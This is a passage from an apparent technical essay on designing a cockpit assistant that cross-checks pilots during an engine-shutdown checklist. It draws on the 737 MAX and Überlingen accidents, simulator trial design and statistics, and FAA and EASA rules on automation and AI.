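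If the machine checked 200 actions on each flight, the pilot would get about two false alerts per flight and a true one about every five flights. If so many false alerts led pilots to dismiss half of all alerts without looking, the checks would stop about 48 errors in 100 instead of 95.

An alert can also be correct but useless. Dismukes and Berman counted about 15 departures from procedure per flight, while CIAIAC cites airline audits that found 1.85. The gap probably reflects what the observers chose to count. A machine that flagged all 15 would be correct each time, but most of its alerts would be about harmless departures, such as a late callout.

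### Which actions to check, and how strongly to interrupt

A designer can limit interruptions by checking fewer actions. If the machine checked only five hard-to-undo actions per flight, the pilot would get a false alert about once in 20 flights. But with the same error rates, still only 9 per cent of the alerts would be true. To raise that share, the designer has to check actions that pilots get wrong more often or flag a smaller share of correct ones.

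Choosing which engine to shut down may be an action of the first sort, because pilots do it rarely and under stress. If they chose the wrong engine 1 time in 100, about half of the machine's objections would be justified. Nobody has reliably measured how often pilots make this mistake.

The machine can flag fewer correct actions by requiring two signs of an error before it raises a full alert. Suppose it compares the pilot's choice of engine with the oil temperatures and, separately, with the oil pressures. Each comparison catches 95 per cent of wrong choices and flags 1 per cent of correct ones. If their errors are independent, both will flag about 90 per cent of wrong choices, down from 95 per cent for one comparison, and only 0.01 per cent of correct ones. If the pilot chooses wrongly once in 1,000 times, about 90 per cent of the full alerts would then be true. If both comparisons depend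 on the same faulty component, the benefit could largely disappear.

How strongly the machine should interrupt depends on how much harm a missed error or a needless interruption would do. When 9 per cent of alerts are true, the pilot deals with about ten and a half false alerts for each real error. Interrupting is worthwhile if missing the error would do more than ten and a half times the harm of a needless interruption. Cutting the fuel to a healthy engine easily justifies an interruption of a few seconds. A mistyped radio frequency may not, since the pilot will usually discover it when nobody answers.

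*AIRHILT* (2025), a testbed for assistants that detect traffic conflicts, uses graded advisories based on radio calls, camera images and aircraft positions. For the engine 1 checklist, the grades might look like this:

| Pilot's action | What the machine compares it with | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the checklist with the fuel balance unchecked | Items still open | The item stays highlighted, with no sound |
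| Selects an altitude for the descent | The height the aircraft can hold on one engine, and the terrain | The number flashes and a short tone sounds |
| Says "engine two" when starting the checklist | Oil temperature and pressure of both engines | A voice says "engine two oil temperature is normal" |
| Touches master switch 2 | The engine the pilot named, and both engines' readings | The voice alert sounds at once and the switch stays locked |

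The designer must decide separately whether a pilot who insists should be able to override the lock. In a fire, even a short delay to a correct action is more harmful, so the designer would have to weigh that harm against the lock's benefit again.

### When the machine cannot tell

The Madrid crew could not tell a warning system that had found nothing wrong from one that was not working. An assistant that stays silent whenever it agrees would create the same problem. For critical actions, the assistant should report whether it agrees, disagrees, or cannot check.

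The third answer also gives the machine an alternative to a false alert. If engine noise garbles the pilot's words, the machine can ask "which engine?" instead of announcing an error. If an oil-pressure sensor has failed, it can tell the pilot that it has compared only the temperatures. The pilot then knows what is still unchecked and can look at the remaining instruments before touching the fuel switch.

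## Settling disagreements and handing over unfinished work

Suppose the pilot says "engine two" and the assistant reports that engine 1 is the one overheating. The cross-check has exposed a disagreement but has not settled it. The designer has to write the rule for settling it in advance, because a pilot with a failing engine has little time to work one out. There are four basic rules:

- Pause and ask: no control moves until the pilot and the machine agree.
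- Pilot decides: the machine gives its objection, and the pilot's choice stands.
- Machine decides within a limit: the machine acts or blocks an action, but only up to a fixed point.
- Safe default: the aircraft stays in, or moves to, a state that is tolerable whichever of them is wrong.

### The case for and against each rule

Pausing works for most disagreements about an overheating engine. It does little harm if the engine can run for another minute, and it gives the pilot time to compare the oil pressures. But a fire gets worse during a pause, and if the pilot never answers, a pause with no time limit leaves the problem unresolved.

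The usual rule in aviation is to let the pilot decide, as the pilot has final responsibility for the flight. The pilot may be aware of something the machine has not detected, such as high ground ahead, and sensors can fail. But the pilots at Kegworth and Taipei confidently blamed the wrong engine. Under this rule, a machine could have warned them but would have had to let them carry on. The rule also assumes that the pilot is conscious and thinking clearly.

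A machine that decides within a limit can act faster than any discussion would allow, and it still works if the pilot is incapacitated. However, a faulty sensor can make it act wrongly or block a correct action, so the limit has to keep the aircraft safe even when the machine is wrong.

With a safe default, the pilot and the assistant can wait until the aircraft is out of danger to settle who is right. If they disagree about shutting down engine 1, for example, they can leave it at idle with the fuel on. Some situations, such as an engine fire, have no safe default.

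### The 737 MAX accidents

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and on both a software function repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' corrections.

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines made the control column feel too light when the aircraft was close to a stall. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2020) describes what happened when that sensor gave a false high reading:

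1. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
2. The pilot used an electric trim switch to move the stabiliser back.
3. Releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again.

Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its starting position. As an illustration, if each command added 10 units of nose-down trim and the pilot removed only 8, the stabiliser would be 10 units out of place after five cycles. The real movements also added up, until the crews could not hold the nose up with the control column alone.

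The pilots formally had final authority, but the MCAS software did not register their corrections as a rejection of its commands. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. The alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator.

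The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew faced the same fault and landed safely. The Anchorage Daily News (2019) reports that a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, seems to have been crucial. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, so the lack of a good rule for disagreement is only part of the explanation. For example, a repair workshop had miscalibrated the sensor.

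After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software. This still depended on the crew recognising the problem and responding in time. The second crash followed four months later. Before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA required much deeper changes:

- The software compares both sensors and does not activate MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
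- MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and the trim switch no longer resets it.
- MCAS stops moving the stabiliser while the pilot still has enough control to manoeuvre with the column.
- A monitor compares the flight control computers and shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands.

The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

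Two sensors can show that one of them is wrong, but not which one. Switching MCAS off when they disagree is reasonable because the aircraft can fly safely without it, which flight tests confirmed, according to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). EASA also agreed with Boeing that the company would later improve the angle-of-attack data, first on the 737-10 and then on aircraft already in service.

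### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and, if a collision is likely, instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, and the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* set out the last seconds:

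| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| About 35 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 5 | The Tupolev's copilot points out for the second time that TCAS is ordering a climb |

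Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard. When the copilot first objected, the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot had no assigned duties on that flight, and nobody followed up on his objection.

The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction, but it also ranked air traffic control as the main protection against collisions. The BFU found that neither the airline's rules nor the international documents clearly covered contradictory instructions. The Boeing's operator had trained its crews to follow TCAS. The BFU assumes that the Tupolev crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend.

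The investigators concluded that a crew must follow TCAS instructions even though the pilot has final responsibility, because the crew has no better basis for a decision in the seconds available. Each instruction also depends on the other aircraft doing the opposite, so a pilot who ignores it can cause a collision even when the other crew responds correctly.

A similar conflict had occurred over Japan the year before. According to the FAA, a controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend while its TCAS issued an instruction to climb. The crew followed the controller, so both aircraft were descending, the other one on TCAS instructions. The 747 dived abruptly to avoid a collision, seriously injuring nine people.

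In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says. From November 2003, strengthened procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, stressed that pilots should never manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction. In 2004, the BFU asked for uniform rules on following TCAS, with an exception if following an instruction would endanger the aircraft, and for TCAS instructions to appear automatically on controllers' screens. A new version of TCAS, published in 2008, can reverse its instructions in more situations, including some where both aircraft are climbing or both are descending.

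The clearer rule did not end the problem. Squawk7777 (2013), posting on a pilots' forum, quotes a summary of the Swiss investigation into a 2011 near-collision close to Bern. One crew followed TCAS at first, then went back to the controller's instructions. The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

### How the four rules would have worked

| Rule | 737 MAX | Überlingen |
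|---|---|---|
| Pause and ask | Workable if MCAS stopped moving the stabiliser during the pause | About 35 seconds left, and the controller did not know about the TCAS instructions |
| Pilot decides | The pilots kept correcting, but MCAS acted again after each correction | The commander decided wrongly |
| Machine decides within a limit | A limit on the total movement would have left the pilots in control | Obeying TCAS would have prevented the collision |
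| Safe default | Switch MCAS off | None the crew could rely on |

The Tupolev crew might have avoided the collision by levelling off, since the Boeing was descending. But they did not know it was descending, and if both aircraft had stayed level, the two would have remained on a collision course.

A rule of always following the pilot, or always following the machine, would therefore have failed in one of the two cases. TCAS had current information from both aircraft, while MCAS relied on one faulty sensor. MCAS also repeatedly moved the stabiliser itself, whereas TCAS gave the crew an instruction.

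Aviation authorities have decided in advance which source a pilot should follow when TCAS and another source disagree, because the pilot cannot investigate in time. The pilot still keeps some authority through the exception for a dangerous instruction. A designer can treat an engine shutdown the same way, by settling the urgent cases in advance and leaving the slower ones to the pilot.

### An automated pilot that avoided threats by itself

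In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues studied automation that acts within a limit. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, 28 people aged 19 to 35 worked as analysts, not pilots, in a simulated surveillance aircraft, identifying ships while an automated pilot flew. Some ships could damage the aircraft if it came too close.

One version of the automated pilot followed waypoints, and the participant had to redirect it around dangerous ships. The other steered around them by itself. In simplified form, its rule was:

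closing speed ≤ k × distance to the danger zone

If k is 0.5 per minute, the aircraft may approach at up to 2 miles per minute from 4 miles away, but only at up to half a mile per minute from 1 mile away. At the edge it may not approach at all. The program chose the command closest to its planned one that obeyed this rule for every ship, but when there were many ships, sometimes no command obeyed it for all of them.

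The threat-avoiding version reduced damage when there were many ships, but the flights took longer. Agbeyibor and colleagues combined damage and time in a score from 0 to 1. With many ships, the middle half of the scores spanned 0.057 with threat avoidance and 0.163 with waypoints. With few ships, the spans were 0.069 and 0.083. The researchers conclude that automation made performance more predictable.

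That holds for a typical run, but the measure leaves out the best and worst quarters of the scores. In a few runs, the program found no safe command and kept flying into danger without warning. If the participant did not notice and reroute the aircraft, it took damage.

With many ships, 70.3 per cent of participants passed a question about the situation when using waypoints, compared with 44.4 per cent when using threat avoidance. With few ships, the results did not differ between the two versions. The drop may be real, but one question may have been harder than the other. After the waypoint flight, participants had to estimate how many red ships had appeared, while after the threat avoidance flight they had to choose the emptiest quarter of the search area.

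Agbeyibor and colleagues also found that participants looked at the control screen about as much with either version, so looking at it did not ensure that they understood the situation. Airline pilots might have noticed more of the failures. Even so, a machine that acts within a limit should alert the person supervising it when it can no longer keep to that limit, since they may otherwise assume that it is still working.

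### Rules for engine 1

For the engine-shutdown checklist, the designer could combine the four rules like this:

- If the pilot refuses an action, the assistant gives its reason once and leaves the control alone. It raises the item again only if the pilot asks, a reminder falls due, or a reading gets worse.
- If the pilot moves a lever back after the assistant has moved it, that counts as a refusal. The assistant does not move the lever again without new consent.
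- If the pilot and the assistant name different engines, the display shows both engines' oil pressure and vibration, and the pilot chooses again before any control moves.
- If the pilot reaches for the healthy engine's master switch, it stays locked unless the pilot uses the guarded manual release.
- If the pilot does not answer two requests, the assistant calls the resting colleague. Meanwhile, it follows the plan for an empty seat, which brings engine 1 to idle but leaves the fuel on.

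The manual release is the most debatable part. A pilot as certain as the one at Taipei might use it to shut down the working engine. Without a release, a faulty sensor could keep fuel flowing to a burning engine while the pilot tried to shut the fuel off. The release is worth having if it requires a separate, deliberate movement, so that the pilot has time to hear "engine two oil temperature is normal".

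A pilot who is short of oxygen may answer promptly and still be wrong, so checking only for a missing reply will not catch every incapacitation. The assistant could also call the colleague whenever the pilot overrides its objection to a critical action. In single-pilot operations, someone on the ground would have to take the call.

### Stopping one item

Suppose the pilot has started the checklist for engine 1, set the thrust on engine 2 and armed a descent to 24,000 feet. The assistant proposes "thrust lever one to idle". Before the pilot can answer, the controller tells the pilot to stay level for two minutes because of traffic below. The aircraft cannot stay level on engine 2 alone, so the pilot says "hold thrust lever one, traffic below".

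1. The assistant repeats "holding thrust lever one" and leaves the lever where it is.
2. It also holds the items that depend on that lever, which are the decision about shutting down the engine and the master switch.
3. It continues with the other items. It counts down to starting the auxiliary power unit, shows the fuel page, and keeps watching the oil temperatures.
4. It reminds the pilot after two minutes, or sooner if the temperature passes a set limit. The reminder does not move the lever.
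5. Once the traffic has passed, the pilot says "resume thrust lever one". The assistant checks both engines again and makes a new request.

The pilot loses the assistant's help with one lever for two minutes, whereas the Cranfield prototype would have shut off completely. EASA accepted a similar idea on the 737 MAX. The plane's stick shaker vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and the revised procedure lets pilots use a circuit breaker to stop it when the warning is false.

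The designer has to list beforehand which items depend on which others. If the assistant put only the lever item on hold, it might go on to ask for the fuel switch while the pilot still needed thrust from engine 1.

### What the next pilot needs to know

Suppose the resting colleague comes back and takes over the checklist. The colleague sees that one item is unfinished and thrust lever 1 is still at cruise power. Without knowing about the traffic, the colleague might assume that the pilot had forgotten the lever, and pull it back. The colleague therefore needs to know what the pilot and the assistant have done, what has failed, what is still pending, and why.

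Unavailable equipment counts as a failure. At Überlingen, one Zurich controller had gone to rest, leaving a colleague to handle all the traffic. Maintenance had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision. The written notices did not explain this, the controllers had not read them, and nothing on the screen showed the alert was off. The BFU recommended that the controller's workstation display such failures.

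A handover can also come too late. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, criticise autopilots that disconnect themselves when they can no longer cope, because the pilot may then get control at the worst possible time. They propose showing how much control the autopilot has left:

remaining share = 1 − control in use / maximum control

When an autopilot is using 90 per cent of the available control movement, the pilot can take over before the remaining 10 per cent runs out, or keep supervising and give the autopilot information about the fault. In simulations with one airline pilot and several students, both arrangements kept the aircraft closer to its intended path. The equivalent for a checklist assistant is to warn the pilot early that it has lost a sensor it needs for a later item.

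### The action log

The assistant can keep a log as it works, with unfinished items at the top. In the example, suppose the auxiliary power unit did not start. The log might look like this:

| Time | Item | Who acted and who checked | Measured result | Status and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:19 | Start auxiliary power unit | Assistant acted, pilot did not object | Not running | Failed after one attempt |
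| 02:18 | Thrust lever 1 to idle | Nobody yet | Lever at cruise power | Pilot holding it, traffic below |
| – | Decide on shutdown, then master switch 1 | Nobody yet | Engine 1 running | Waiting for thrust lever 1 |
| 02:17 | Descend to 24,000 feet | Pilot armed it, assistant checked | Aircraft level | Waiting for the controller |
| 02:16 | Maximum continuous thrust on engine 2 | Pilot acted, assistant checked | Thrust as set | Done |
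| 02:15 | Start checklist for engine 1 | Pilot acted, assistant checked | Oil temperature high on engine 1, normal on engine 2 | Done |

The log records what somebody did separately from what the aircraft measured afterwards. If it recorded only the command to start the auxiliary power unit, the colleague taking over might count on a generator that was not running. The log also records the pilot's reason for the hold, which cannot be inferred from the lever position alone.

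The assistant's errors can get into its own log, so the colleague should compare at least the logged engine readings and lever positions with the ordinary instruments before touching anything.

### A twenty-second briefing

The log gives the details, but the pilot who has been flying can explain the plan much faster. In this case, the pilot might say:

"Engine one's oil temperature is high and engine two's is normal. The auxiliary power unit didn't start, so a shutdown would leave us with one generator. We're leaving thrust lever one where it is until the traffic below has passed, and then we'll bring it to idle."

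This takes about 20 seconds. The colleague then reads both oil temperatures from the instruments and repeats the next step and the reason for the hold. Meanwhile, the assistant compares the briefing with the log. If the pilot says "lever two" by mistake, the assistant can point out the difference before the colleague acts.

The colleague says "I have the checklist" only after the briefing, and the pilot confirms it aloud. The pilot remains responsible for the held items until that exchange. If the aircraft needs attention during the briefing, they stop and start again from the unfinished items.

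The briefing has to be short because crews had trouble working together again after an interrupted rest and often skipped a longer handover when they were busy. When the colleague reads back the plan, the pilot also gets some idea of whether that person is awake enough to help. This is only a rough test, because someone can repeat a sentence without being ready to make a decision.

A pilot may also have to take over because the assistant has failed. A separate display should then keep the last version of the log and show when it stopped updating. Any command without a measured result should move to the top of the log, because the control may have stopped partway.

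## Testing the cross-check and getting it approved

To learn how many errors the redesigned engine-shutdown checklist stops with its requests, locks and action log, researchers would have to put pilots in a simulator, introduce errors and count how many take effect. The Cranfield trial introduced no errors, and Skitka's experiments introduced them only in the automated aid.

### A trial of the two arrangements

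The trial would compare two versions of the same intelligent assistant. Both would use the same software to diagnose faults, the same displays and voice, and the same failures, including an overheating engine 1. Only the order of acting and checking would differ:

- In the collaborative version, the assistant names a lever and waits for the pilot's answer. The pilot also names a control before moving it, and the assistant compares the choice with the engine readings before confirming.
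- In the timed version, the assistant names a lever, counts down and moves it unless the pilot objects. The pilot moves controls without announcing them, and the assistant objects afterwards if something looks wrong.

The timed version needs a button that holds a single item and a countdown long enough for a slow check. Otherwise, the trial might show only that a badly designed timer does worse than a well-designed request.

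A third group of ordinary two-pilot crews should face the same failures, because EASA judged eMCO by whether it would be as safe as flying with two pilots. One pilot in each crew would secretly work for the researchers and make the same errors as the assistant.

A pilot who has caught one planted error will look for the next, so the first error is the most informative. It should come after routine flying in which the assistant has made several correct proposals. Researchers would randomly assign each pilot to one version for that flight. Each pilot could then fly the other version, so that researchers could compare the same pilot's workload on both.

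### Planting errors on both sides

Errors by the assistant are easy to program. It can propose shutting down engine 2, move the right lever before the pilot has set thrust on the other engine, report a step as finished when it did not happen, or stay silent while engine 1 overheats.

Some of these errors should start in a sensor that feeds both the assistant and the display, so the trial also measures how often the two checks fail together.

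*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 analysis for NASA by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, describes a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that could help researchers choose the errors. The analysis deals with small electric aircraft that take off vertically, but the method applies to any shared task. Analysts go through combinations of actions by the people and machines, looking for gaps, overlaps, bad transfers and mismatches in authority. With the engine 1 checklist, a gap would arise if the pilot and the assistant each thought the other was turning off the fuel.

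Researchers need more than one way to test the assistant's check of the pilot, because a pilot cannot make an honest mistake on request. They can feed thousands of recorded or simulated pilot actions into the assistant to see which ones it flags. This is easy to do, but it tests only whether the assistant detects errors. They can also privately ask a pilot in the simulator to reach for master switch 2. This tests the microphones, sensors and timing, but a pilot who knows the assistant is right will give way at once.

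To learn whether a pilot who feels certain would listen to the automation, researchers have to make a real mistake likely. The cabin crew could report smoke on the right-hand side just as a controller interrupts the pilot's check of the engine display. Many pilots would still choose the correct engine. If one in five chose the wrong one, the researchers would need about 160 pilots to observe 32 real mistakes.

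### What to measure

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Errors caught before effect | Share of errors that somebody stops before thrust falls or the fuel valve starts to close |
| Time to catch | Seconds from the first visible or audible sign of the error to the objection |
| False challenges | Objections per 100 correct actions, counted separately for pilot and assistant |
| Flying performance | Departures from the assigned height and speed, and missed radio calls |
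| Workload | The pilot's own rating, plus reaction times on a small extra task |
| Awareness of the assistant's actions | The pilot's briefing to a returning colleague, marked against the action log |

The average time to catch an error can mislead because it leaves out errors that nobody catches. Suppose pilots using the collaborative version catch all ten errors in an average of 9 seconds, while those using the timed version catch only the four easiest, in an average of 4 seconds. The timed version would look faster even though its pilots missed six errors. Reporting the share of all errors caught within 5, 10 and 20 seconds avoids this problem.

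Before the first flight, the researchers also have to decide what counts as an error. Neogi and colleagues describe a computer simulation by Pennsylvania State University in which somebody had to notice a drone's weakening battery before it ran out of energy. No form of monitoring was perfect. Accuracy depended on who had which information, when they checked, and whether the researchers compared the operation with its practical goal or an idealised procedure. For example, a pilot who leaves engine 1 at idle departs from a shutdown checklist but may have made the safer choice.

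Other work sometimes led agents in that simulation to put off monitoring until it was too late. A trial in a quiet cockpit would miss this problem, so some of the assistant's requests should arrive while the pilot is on the radio or managing a descent.

The trial should also include a failure that no checklist fits. Neogi and colleagues cite a US review of major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 per cent of them, and in more than 45 per cent of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. An assistant that performs well on known failures could still hinder a pilot who has to improvise.

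### Why satisfaction and stated trust are not enough

A pilot may be very satisfied with an assistant that never interrupts, even if it misses all the pilot's errors, because a pilot who does not know about an error has no reason to complain.

*Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, by Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026), reports the results of an online questionnaire completed by 125 active, former and prospective commercial pilots. Of these, 80.8 per cent rejected smaller crews. On a scale from 1 to 5, average acceptance was 2.12 for eMCO and 1.59 for SiPO. Pilots who trusted automation more tended to be more accepting, with a correlation of 0.32.

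A correlation of that size accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the rankings, although Kranich and colleagues call trust a key determinant of acceptance. A single survey also cannot show which attitude caused the other. More importantly for a cross-check, nobody in the survey had to catch an error. In the study by Ranes and colleagues, trust scores did not predict how long Army aviators left their automation on.

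The trial should still collect pilots' opinions, because they can reveal a confusing timer or an alert that crews would try to silence. These opinions help explain why errors got through, but they cannot replace the count.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose that 300 pilots each receive one wrong proposal from the assistant, and all 300 catch it. The true miss rate need not be zero, because a rare miss may simply not have occurred yet. If the true rate is m and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials is:

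(1 − m)^n

The 95 per cent upper limit is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, so 300 trials without a miss give a limit of about 1 per cent. If the true miss rate were higher than that, 300 trials would pass without a miss less than one time in 20.

| Independent trials, no misses | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
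|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The Cranfield trial had four pilots. Even if each had met one planted error and caught it, pilots in general might still miss about half of such errors. If twelve pilots, the number in NASA's cockpit test of its diversion tool, had each done the same, the miss rate could still be as high as 22 per cent.

One miss in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent, and the researchers would need around 470 trials with only one miss to bring it back to 1 per cent.

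Repeated trials with the same pilot are not independent, because a pilot who confirms by habit will tend to do so every time. Suppose 30 pilots face ten errors each, and the results for any one pilot have a correlation of 0.2. The usual correction divides the 300 trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. This gives the equivalent of about 107 independent trials and an upper limit of 2.8 per cent, before allowing for pilots learning to expect errors.

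Comparing the two arrangements takes a different calculation. If pilots miss 40 per cent of errors with the timed version and 10 per cent with the collaborative one, a trial with 32 pilots in each group has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 20 and 10 per cent, a trial needs about 200 pilots in each group for the same chance. With only twelve in each group, if nobody in one group missed the error, at least five in the other would have to miss it for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

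Few research projects could recruit 400 airline pilots, but a group of airlines could add one planted error to each of the simulator visits that pilots already make regularly for training and checks. A trial with 32 pilots in each group would be a reasonable start because it would reveal a large difference between the arrangements, though it could not show that either was safe enough.

### What the existing rules require

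European and American rules for large airliners share the same numbering, and three of them bear directly on a cross-check.

Rule 25.1302 deals with crew error. As Neogi and colleagues summarise it, controls and displays must be clear and let the crew understand the effects of their actions. Equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and the crew must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, the design must also help a trained crew manage foreseeable errors. A timer that leaves the pilot unsure who should turn off the fuel would be hard to defend under this rule, as would an override that also stops every other task.

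Rule 25.1309 limits how often equipment failures may endanger the aircraft and requires alerts so that the crew can respond. For failures that could destroy the aircraft, regulators' guidance sets the limit at about one per billion flight hours. No simulator trial can demonstrate a rate that low, so manufacturers combine failure rates in an analysis. If the assistant proposed the wrong engine in one shutdown out of 10,000, and a trial showed that pilots missed at most 1 per cent of such proposals, the manufacturer could claim no more than one unnoticed error in a million shutdowns. That claim would hold only for pilots and conditions like those in the trial.

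Rule 25.1322 ranks alerts by urgency as warnings, cautions and advisories, and requires warnings and cautions to attract attention through at least two senses. The designer must also limit false and nuisance alerts. The designer therefore needs to rank the assistant's objection "engine two oil temperature is normal" with the aircraft's other alerts, so that it does not drown out a fire warning.

### What NASA's researchers found missing

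According to Neogi and colleagues, the rules on equipment failure and crew error are based on the assumption that the aircraft is a tool and the pilots are responsible for using it safely. Giving a machine the authority to act while the pilot remains responsible for the result can cause problems, because the pilot then has the extra task of monitoring the machine. The timed arrangement divides authority and responsibility this way every time the assistant moves a lever.

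Safety analysts also have to state how they expect the crew to respond to each failure. They can often rely on long experience for a conventional cockpit, but not for a new division of work, so Neogi and colleagues expect the evidence to come from dedicated studies, including simulations with pilots. The analysts have to show that the pilot would have enough time, awareness and skill to intervene. Boeing, for example, wrongly assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within three seconds.

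After the 737 MAX accidents, aviation authorities asked committees of SAE International, which writes engineering standards, to address these human responses in safety assessments. The committees had begun drafting reports by 2025, but the industry still had no well-established common document on how to validate assumptions about crews or how much justification those assumptions need.

Neogi and colleagues also note that researchers have studied how people fail much more than how they succeed. Before moving a task to a machine, a designer would want to know whether the task also keeps the pilot informed enough to handle a surprise. They recommend introducing new arrangements in stages, beginning with work such as firefighting or hurricane relief, where the benefit may justify an unknown risk. They don't set a pass mark or number of trials, so a manufacturer would have to agree on both with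 the regulator.

### Cooperation and collaboration in EASA's terms

EASA has begun to write guidance for systems that use machine learning. The second issue of its concept paper on artificial intelligence, which EASA published in 2024, sorts them by how much authority the human user keeps. These are the levels closest to a checklist assistant:

| Level | What the system does | The user's authority |
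|---|---|---|
| 1B, assistance | Supports a decision that the user makes | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides and acts, while the user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions fairly independently, while the user can still intervene in every action | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, while the user can override selected decisions after an alert | Limited |

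In cooperation, the system helps the user reach the user's own goal by performing tasks the designer fixed in advance. In collaboration, the user and the system pursue a shared goal, maintain the same understanding of the situation and can reassign tasks as they go. Communication is essential only for collaboration. EASA's example of collaboration (2B) is a virtual co-pilot that discusses changes of plan with the pilot in ordinary language.

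These levels don't correspond neatly to collaborative teaming and action-and-response sequencing. EASA defines authority as the ability to decide without the other party's approval. An assistant that waits for "confirm" before moving thrust lever 1 has no such authority over the lever, and the checklist fixes the assistant's tasks in advance. On those grounds, the collaborative version of the engine 1 checklist fits level 2A, even though its two-way communication resembles level 2B.

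The timed version could also fit 2A if the pilot has time to cross-check each decision. One of EASA's examples at that level is a system that decides to continue an automatic landing while the pilot can still abandon it. If the countdown is too short for that check, the designer would have difficulty claiming that the pilot has full authority. EASA tells applicants to choose the higher level when in doubt.

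A system's level also reflects the most it can do, even if it rarely does that much. The redesigned checklist prompts for consent while the pilot is in the seat, but it brings engine 1 to idle by itself if nobody answers. This automatic action, meant for an empty seat, might put the whole assistant at Level 3, which the 2024 guidance does not cover.

The classification describes how the user oversees the system, so a system's level does not show that it checks the user. The classification also applies only to systems that contain machine learning. An assistant that follows fixed rules would fall outside it, though the ordinary rules on crew error, failures and alerts would still apply.

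A trial with planted errors fits well with EASA's instruction that applicants describe how people will use the system in specific situations, including ones where it does not perform as expected.

### Where the AI rules stand

None of this AI guidance is binding yet. In November 2025, EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act by proposing its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2 and include human factors.

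Public comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA had still not published its responses in September, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. Until then, the manufacturer of a cockpit assistant has a good idea of the questions it will have to answer but no final list of requirements.

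In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations in which the human user is elsewhere or not involved.

In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) listed questions authorities could ask applicants, including whether the tests cover abnormal and borderline conditions and whether the expected human role is realistic when things go wrong. EASA also warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A trial that counts missed errors and needless refusals would help answer EASA's questions.

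### The dispute over smaller crews

EASA is no longer working towards early approval of eMCO. Since its study ended, EASA has focused its rulemaking on new flight-deck technology for two-pilot crews. A "smart cockpit" that monitors the pilots and reduces their workload might later support other ways of flying, once it has shown a benefit with two pilots. EASA expects to issue a fully revised European safety plan in late 2026, to apply from 2027.

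Progress elsewhere has also slowed. Francis (2025) reports in *RCO Update*, an article for the US pilots' union ALPA, that supporters of eMCO submitted no working paper to ICAO's 2025 assembly. In the United States, 190 House members and 35 senators signed letters supporting the two-pilot standard.

Airlines carry extra pilots on long flights so that each can rest, and supporters of smaller crews argue that eMCO might let two pilots do the work of three or four. Kranich and colleagues note that supporters also hope for lower costs and relief from a shortage of pilots. Francis quotes an ALPA lawyer as saying that Airbus has presented a single-pilot cruise on the A350 as a remedy for fatigue. This is an opponent's account, so it may leave out Airbus's strongest arguments.

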